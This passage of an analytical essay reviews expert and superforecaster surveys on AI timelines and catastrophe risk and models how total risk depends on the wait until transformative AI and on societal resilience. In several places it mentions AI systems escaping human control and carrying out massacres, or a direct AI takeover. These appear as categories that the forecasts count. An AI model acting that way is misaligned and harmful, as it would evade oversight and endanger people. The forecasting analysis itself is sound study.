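The panel is much more cautious about economic growth than the models that Davidson and Epoch AI built. In wave 10, in June and July 2026, panelists had to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under this assumption, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Davidson's explosive growth would be 30% a year. To forecast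 so little growth with such capable AI, most experts must expect strong bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy, though they may not have fully absorbed the assumption.

### The 2022 tournament and the surveys of researchers

In an earlier project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their answers. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so for distant questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

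Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would publicly affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the experts put it at 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Only about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answered, and just five of those experts specialised in AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%.

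The tournament also had a question about "advanced AI", a system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, had two similar questions, one with an easier standard than the tournament's and one with a harder standard. Its users expected the easier standard to be met in 2028 and the harder one in 2040, whereas the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 for theirs.

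AI Impacts, a research group, has instead surveyed large numbers of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. For its fourth round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The group published the results in September 2026, when the answers were over 18 months old. It thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these conferences.

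| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Median date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | October 2022 | "Weak" AGI | 2028 | Hadshar |
| Metaculus users | October 2022 | "Strong" AGI | 2040 | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 | Hadshar |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | Advanced AI | 2046 | Hadshar |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 | Portfolio |
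| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | The same | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |

AI Impacts has asked the question about tasks since 2016. The median date was 2061 in that year's survey, 2059 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023.

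### How wording moves the answers

In the December 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task by 2042 but not every occupation until 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart, though it thinks the different definitions and question formats may contribute. An earlier round had a gap of 69 years. One of LEAP's researchers has argued that people can reasonably dispute equating occupations with tasks, and a job may involve more than its listed tasks. But it is hard to see what part of a job would take machines another half-century, so the later date probably reflects how the question was asked as much as what researchers expect.

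A looser definition of AGI can bring the date much closer. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said it already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. The LEAP experts, surveyed a few months earlier, gave a median of 2050.

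The answer format matters most for small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Percentages probably lead people to give whole numbers, and the lightning example may lead them to give tiny ones, so neither figure seems to reflect a settled belief.

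*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post that cites this result, is mainly about LEAP's first wave. The institute had panelists work with three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow one, AI could already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post objects that there was no option for near-stagnation, so even the "slow" answer might lead people to expect a lot of progress. One of LEAP's researchers replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

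The second objection led to a correction. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute had reported these shares as the scenarios' probabilities. In the post's example, someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 should predict that close to 100% of volcanologists will later say it erupted. The institute rewrote the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in wave 8 does not have this problem, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

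Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version before the discussion began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The authors attribute most of the difference to who chose to attend, the added word "unimpeded", the use of answer ranges and two more years of AI progress. They can't separate these causes, but people who come to hear about existential risk are probably not typical of AI researchers.

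### Catastrophe without a takeover

In wave 9, in May and June 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity (today over 800 million people) within five years. The median expert put the chance at 10% from any cause and 5% from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Using the same definition, the XPT superforecasters gave about 9% for any cause and 2% for AI in 2022. The totals are close, but AI accounts for much more of the later one, perhaps partly because superforecasters have usually worried less about AI than experts have.

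The same wave included forecasts that assumed slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, though by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Panelists on both sides thought that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. But a conditional forecast does not show that speed causes the extra risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that people usually want a causal answer from such questions, but the condition may only be correlated with something else. Rapid progress may come with an arms race and weak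 regulation, which would be dangerous at any speed. The slow scenario also assumes that AI becomes a capable assistant, so the panel gave no risk forecast for a world in which AI stalls.

The panelists were forecasting deaths, and it is hard to tell from a death toll who is in control. A pandemic that a terrorist designed with an AI tool would count, and so would a massacre by AI systems that had escaped human control. A coup that used AI to set up a permanent dictatorship would not count if it killed few people. Neither would a slow collapse that killed a billion people over forty years, if no five-year period reached the threshold. The forecasts therefore mix direct takeover with indirect risk and leave out some of the slower ways AI could do lasting damage.

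War is harder to classify. If AI exposed one side's nuclear submarines and that side launched its missiles in fear, nuclear weapons would have caused the deaths, and it is unclear whether a panelist would call the catastrophe AI-related. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

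With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the AI figure is 2%, roughly 30% of the total, so the total would be about 7% and the remainder again about 5%. If panelists had expected AI to make wars and pandemics much more likely but counted these as non-AI events, the remainder should have been larger with rapid progress. This suggests that they either counted such effects as AI risk or expected them to be small. Subtracting medians is crude, so this is only weak evidence.

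Panelists were much more confident that AI would cause smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be either errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This could happen without any disaster that meets the panel's definition of catastrophe.

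Few surveys have asked researchers to divide the risk by cause. The 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did so for existential risk from AI, listing war and misuse separately from scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The safety and governance researchers who answered disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 37.9% of respondents named malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, economic upheaval and weaker institutions, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Fewer chose misaligned AI systems. The survey had 103 respondents, so one answer moves a share by about a percentage point, and the main danger of the next ten years may not be the main source of existential risk. Still,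 about two-thirds of respondents chose malicious use or structural effects over misaligned AI.

Interviews give a similar impression. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them listed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. The interviewers did not ask how likely concentrated power was to end in an existential catastrophe, so the interviews do not show how many researchers think it could.

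The word "catastrophic" also covers very different levels of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The 272 experts rated harms on a severity scale. In the version MIT FutureTech published, the top level starts at one million deaths and also includes global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher, and it does not include democratic collapse.

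Definitions of existential catastrophe vary just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The study counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. This definition excludes a stable, prosperous dictatorship and a humanity that lives comfortably but no longer controls its future. AI Impacts' question about "permanent and severe disempowerment" would include the second outcome, whether humans lost control in a sudden takeover or gradually. In December 2024 the median answer was 10%, double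 the previous year's, and the mean was 18.3%.

### How accurate the forecasters are

Nobody has measured how well people forecast AI over several decades. The evidence for superforecasters comes from much shorter periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A larger analysis in 2026 covered about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, some looking several years ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

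By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written page and so a weak source, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that then occurred, and experts 24.6%. If those figures are right, both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more, despite having the best general forecasting record.

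In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but the median for the same event by 2100 was only 3%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Some of the inconsistency may reflect the low effort people put into an unpaid follow-up, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between long-range forecasts.

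Although LEAP's forecasts are recent, some already look too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best AI to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The Mythos preview had almost reached that by 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Reaching eight hours from Mythos's level takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at METR's original, slower pace, so the experts' date requires progress to slow a great deal.

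*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of the problems. If mathematicians accept the proof, it came fourteen years before the deadline. A 60% forecast for 2040 allows for an early success, but the experts who gave 30% would have been badly wrong.

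The AI Impacts surveys show a similar drift. In 2016 the median researcher thought that machines able to do every task were 45 years away, and in 2024 the median was 18 years. Forecasters who used all their evidence would not expect to revise their dates in one direction, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the early surveys' dates were too late. But forecasts can also be too early. The AI Futures Project's scenario for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred, and dates that became earlier during a boom could become later after it. On balance, the record is a reason to place AGI somewhat earlier than LEAP's median of 2050, though it can't show by how much.

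It offers no such correction for the risk figures. No AI-related catastrophe on LEAP's scale has happened, so there is no outcome to score a forecast of 2% or 20% against. Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate its dangers, but they could just as well overestimate how easily those abilities lead to mass death.

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts from leading language models. On 10 September the median forecast of four models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the LEAP experts' figures. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The institute also uses the models to forecast other harms, including human-caused epidemics. In July one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, but that benchmark tests questions that resolve soon.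 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a poll of general-purpose language models from many developers, using AI Impacts' extinction question. The 10% figure equals the median human answer from December 2024. Models learn from text that discusses such surveys, so they may be repeating the researchers' opinion, and their agreement with the researchers adds little independent evidence.

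## How the length of the wait changes the total risk

The risk that builds up before transformative AI arrives depends less on the best single forecast of the arrival date than on how the probability is divided among short, medium and very long waits.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead people to hold broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI systems comparable to a whole country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median year for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that hardly any of the informed people whose estimates fall outside it understand the question better.

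Individual experts are also unsure. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord converts this into probabilities for US presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is even wider. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

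Amodei and Erdil differ partly because they use different thresholds. Ord's argument also depends on giving rival experts' views a good deal of weight, which someone who has studied the evidence closely may decline to do. METR's November report on Anthropic is a reason to shift Ord's whole distribution earlier, but it isn't enough to cut off the long tail, because the inputs to AI progress may still run short before transformative AI arrives.

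Ord does not think uncertainty lets a government pick whichever arrival date suits it. He compares a government that does so to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may prepare too little for late arrival.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but still concluded that most people should focus on early arrival. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thought an early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. He expected work aimed at early dates to stay mostly useful if AI came late, and thought the reverse was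 less true. One reader doubted that such work does little harm, because AI companies use the same belief in early arrival to justify pushing ahead. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* takes a middle position, accepting broad timelines but planning around roughly the 30th percentile, which on Ord's distribution is between five and twelve years away.

Ord argues that a late pay-off reduces the value of work less than people assume. A book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so a 20% loss would often still leave it ahead. He grants that work aimed at early arrival is worth more because it is neglected.

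The answer also depends on the kind of harm. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a self-described rough note, suggests that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. Efforts to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by preventing AI-enabled coups, probably achieve most if automation is more than ten years away, because a takeover looks less likely after a longer wait and there is then a better chance of a future left to improve. Much of the work on indirect risk has this second aim, so Greenblatt's advice is more convincing for takeover than for indirect risk.

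### State risk and step risk

Whether a long wait is dangerous depends on which risks grow with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and the total grows with the time spent in it. For example, unless people learn to deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition. Humanity faces it once, and postponing or prolonging the move does not in itself increase it.

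Creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, is the usual example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. This total would jump when superintelligence arrived and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or an aligned system could prevent all later ones. The second possibility assumes that the system could remove every other danger and that people would let it.

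Natural risks are mostly state risks, and people often treat human-made risks as step risks, though that classification fits only loosely. Nuclear weapons arrived in a single transition, but the danger from them has continued every year since. Intermediate AI could also create a continuing danger, because once a model that helps people design pathogens is widely available, each year brings new opportunities for misuse. The 2022 analysis lists synthetic biology among the step risks, whereas Forethought counts any increase in engineered pandemics before superintelligence as a yearly risk. Under Forethought's classification, delay adds more to the total risk.

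Estimates of the state risks are small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports Ord's figures from *The Precipice*, which put the existential risk over a century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. With the other risks on the list, the total is roughly 0.3% a century, or 0.003 percentage points a year. The paper's guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. Even if the guesses are wrong by a factor of ten, delay would still remove more risk than it adds.

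According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group, Bostrom took a similar view in his book, judging the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The post also summarises an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space, since we see no sign of any. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, dangers other than AI may be larger than they look. The argument is speculative, because the obstacle may equally lie in the distant past, for instance in the origin of life.

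A more concrete reason to doubt low estimates is that AI short of superintelligence may raise the risk. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence could carry unusually high state risk from engineered pandemics and from war between great powers that fear losing the AI race. Ord's 2020 figures describe the century as a whole, so they can't show whether the 2030s will be worse than average.

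### Adding up the yearly risk

Let h be the yearly hazard rate of a catastrophe, and T the number of years until transformative AI arrives. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h. If h is the same every year, the chance of getting through all T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, and the rest is the cumulative risk:

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T

When the total risk is small, it is close to h × T, the hazard rate times the length of the wait, so doubling the wait nearly doubles it. Over longer waits, each added year raises the total by less, because a first catastrophe can happen in that year only if none has happened before. If the hazard rate stays constant, however small it is, the total approaches 100% as the wait grows.

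If the hazard changes from year to year, the total risk over T years is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T), with a separate hazard for each year. A constant hazard of 0.2% a year gives a total of 18.1% over 100 years. If the hazard starts at 0.2% but shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total is only 3.9%, and it would never pass 4% however long the wait. If it instead grows by a hundredth each year, the total is 28.9%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a well-known version of the falling case, in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will either become secure or perish.

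The step risk, s, enters as one more factor at the end:

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − s)

Intermediate AI can therefore raise the total risk by increasing h during the wait or s at the end of it.

### An ongoing hazard and a lasting legacy

The hazards in this example are invented. Suppose that the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1% a year without intermediate AI, and that intermediate AI raises it to 0.2% for as long as the wait lasts. The waits of 3, 12 and 100 years are Ord's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. The last column shows a different kind of damage, which leaves the yearly hazard at 0.1% but raises the step risk by two percentage points no matter when transformative AI arrives.

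| Wait | Total at 0.1% a year | Total at 0.2% a year | Added by the ongoing hazard | Added by the legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 12 years | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 points | 1.8 points |

A common shortcut gives the shortest and longest waits a weight of 0.3 each and the middle one 0.4. The ongoing hazard then adds about 3.1 points on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 8.6), and more than four-fifths of that comes from the 100-year wait. Using only the median wait would give 1.2 points. Kokotajlo's narrower distribution, with waits of roughly 1, 4 and 25 years, gives an average of 0.9 points, again mostly from the longest wait.

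The legacy could be a regulator that lost its expertise, or a public so used to fabricated evidence that it can no longer agree on a response. This harm is already done when transformative AI arrives, so it adds almost as much risk after a wait of a hundred years as after three. It adds slightly less in the longest wait only because a catastrophe may happen first. The legacy adds 1.9 points on average, and the ongoing hazard adds the same amount as the legacy at a wait of about 20 years. The legacy is therefore the larger problem if AGI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, while the ongoing hazard is larger if AGI arrives around 2057, the rough even-chance date implied by the LEAP experts' answers.

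So ongoing hazards matter most in long waits, while legacies matter in short ones too. Somebody who expects transformative AI in 2028 can reasonably neglect a small yearly danger, but the short wait is no reason to neglect damage to the institutions that will have to manage the transition. Legacies can also fade. If people repaired half of the remaining damage every ten years, the two points would shrink to 1.6 after 3 years, 0.9 after 12 and almost nothing after 100, and the legacy would matter mainly in short waits. Legacies can also be beneficial. Forethought tentatively expects that a wider spread of AI before superintelligence will do more good than harm, for example by improving government decisions.

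### When a longer wait lowers the total

The step risk in the example does not fall with time. If alignment research reduces it, waiting can lower the total risk even though the yearly hazard keeps adding up. With the 2022 analysis's guess of a 50% step risk that falls by one point a year, the same invented hazard of 0.2% a year, and both kinds of catastrophe counted as equally bad, the total is 50% for immediate arrival, about 39% after 12 years and just under 10% after 50. By then the step risk is close to zero, so waiting longer only adds risk.

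Bostrom summarises a model by Binder (2021) for choosing when to stop waiting. Another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of surviving until then. If the step risk s shrinks at a steady rate g and the wait carries an annual risk h, the two proportions are equal when s = h / (h + g). With g at 10% a year and h at 0.1%, waiting stops being worthwhile once the step risk has fallen to about 1%. If intermediate AI doubles h to 0.2%, the threshold rises to about 2%, which the step risk reaches roughly seven years sooner.

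The result depends heavily on what counts as the hazard of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient choosing between a small daily risk of death that accumulates and an operation with a much larger immediate risk. He considers only people alive today, for whom the background hazard includes ageing and disease. They have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is more than 40. When he assumes that safety work reduces the danger over time, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years.

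Those short delays do not apply to the question of total catastrophic risk. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a risk of death of about 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% in the example, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary deaths that do not threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could in theory be best from that perspective if they lowered existential risk.

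### Where the example breaks

The formula treats h as known, but it is uncertain, and this changes the total risk for long waits. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the hazard is 2% a year and a nine-in-ten chance that it is zero. The average is still 0.2%, and the risk over 3 years is almost the same as before. Over 100 years the risk is 8.7% instead of 18.1%, because the hazard is probably zero. Each safe year would also be evidence that the hazard is low.

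The hazard in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. A small disaster may frighten governments into building defences, which lowers the hazard afterwards, or it may weaken governments and raise the hazard. Intermediate AI could raise the hazard by helping more people make biological weapons, and lower it by helping others detect an outbreak.

A more serious problem for the 100-year row is that the hazard and the length of the wait are probably connected. If transformative AI is still missing in 2126, AI has probably stalled or governments have restrained it, and the extra hazard may never have reached the level that people feared in 2026. The LEAP panel also forecasts a much lower risk of an AI-related catastrophe if progress is slow. If the extra hazard in the longest wait were only a quarter as large, it would add 2.2 points instead of 8.6, and the average over the three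 waits would fall from 3.1 points to 1.2. The longest wait would still account for just over half of that average.

The hazards depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The invented figures are plausible for an event that kills a tenth of humanity. LEAP's forecasts for such an event from all causes correspond to roughly 0.1% a year with slow progress and 0.2% with rapid progress, though they include direct takeover. For existential catastrophe, Ord's figures for the state risks imply a hazard of about one-thirtieth of 0.1% a year. Doubling that hazard would add only 0.3 percentage points over a century, and a two-point legacy would be larger than that increase at any of the three waits.

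Forethought points out that a disaster which killed billions but left survivors could make a good future less likely by weakening democracy, cooperation and openness to moral argument. If an ongoing hazard led to such a disaster, survivors would carry the damage into the transition as a legacy. How much a yearly global hazard adds to existential risk therefore depends on how well societies recover from large shocks, a factor the formula leaves out.

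## How small harms could combine into a collapse

The damage a shock does depends on its size and on the society's resilience, which is how large a shock it can absorb and recover from. By reducing resilience, AI could raise the risk of catastrophe even if it caused none of the shocks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI as a risk factor for known dangers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further, arguing that many smaller harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe.

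### How AI could worsen known dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give most weight to rivalry between states. A government that fears losing an AI race may cooperate less with its rivals, skip safety precautions and spend more on autonomous weapons, even if the fear is exaggerated. The race also takes money and attention away from other dangers. Rivalry could tempt states to develop biological weapons, and the UN convention against them had an annual budget of $1.4 million, which Ord said was less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant.

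Power can also shift from governments to companies. In February 2021 Australia proposed a law to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Before the two sides reached an agreement, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Meanwhile, AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found such systems in every major region, in advanced democracies as well as closed autocracies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think this surveillance makes a lasting repressive regime possible, but they don't judge how likely it is.

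Recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, could also contribute to a collapse. Companies design them to keep people on the site, which favours angry and divisive posts. This can polarise voters and make politicians less willing to compromise on laws, including those that would reduce catastrophic risks. Convincing fakes add to the problem because they let people dismiss genuine evidence against themselves as fabricated. In a pandemic the damage would be more direct. Quarantines, masks and vaccination work only if enough people trust the authorities, and social media spread much of the misinformation about Covid-19. Software built to sell advertising could therefore unintentionally make the next pandemic deadlier.

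Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these paths as a diagram. In it, rivalry between states leads to five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance leads only to a stable repressive regime. They suggest that rivalry between states therefore deserves more research, but call this inference speculative because one strong path could matter more than five weak ones. Since they set AI's benefits aside, the diagram can't show AI's net effect on risk. It is useful as a list of mechanisms that researchers can check one at a time.

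### The accumulative hypothesis

In that account, the catastrophe itself still comes mostly from a familiar source, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus. Kasirzadeh considers a collapse caused by AI's own effects, and she distinguishes two ways it could happen. A decisive risk involves one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future. An accumulative risk comes from a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

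She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and describes four stages. The first is a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads through a network because other software relies on that model, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. In the third stage, a cascade, the effects grow as they travel. Other systems may build on the faulty output and enlarge the error, or the disturbance may return to its source and circulate again. The last stage is a transition at a threshold, where a small extra push abruptly changes the whole system, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

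Failures have spread and grown in real power grids and financial markets, but applying the same stages to a whole civilisation is much more speculative. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military, which constantly affect one another. In her political example, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

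She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario for 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda and fabricated videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance is widespread, even in democracies, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. An American and a Chinese bloc have split the world economy between them.

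In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to believe official messages or cooperate with one another. AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

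Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment. It shows well how harms can interact, since a blackout does less damage in a country where people believe what the authorities tell them about it. It is a weaker test of the hypothesis. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A smaller trigger would have shown more clearly that the accumulated harms mattered. The new pathogens don't appear in the final chain of events and the lost jobs play no specific part in it, so it is unclear how many of the five harms the collapse needs.

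### A model of shocks and resilience

A simple model separates the size of the trigger from the weakness of the society. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that one shock hits each year and that its size follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most shocks are small and very large ones are rare. Society collapses if the shock is larger than its resilience, R. The chance of this in a given year is

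yearly risk = e^(−R)

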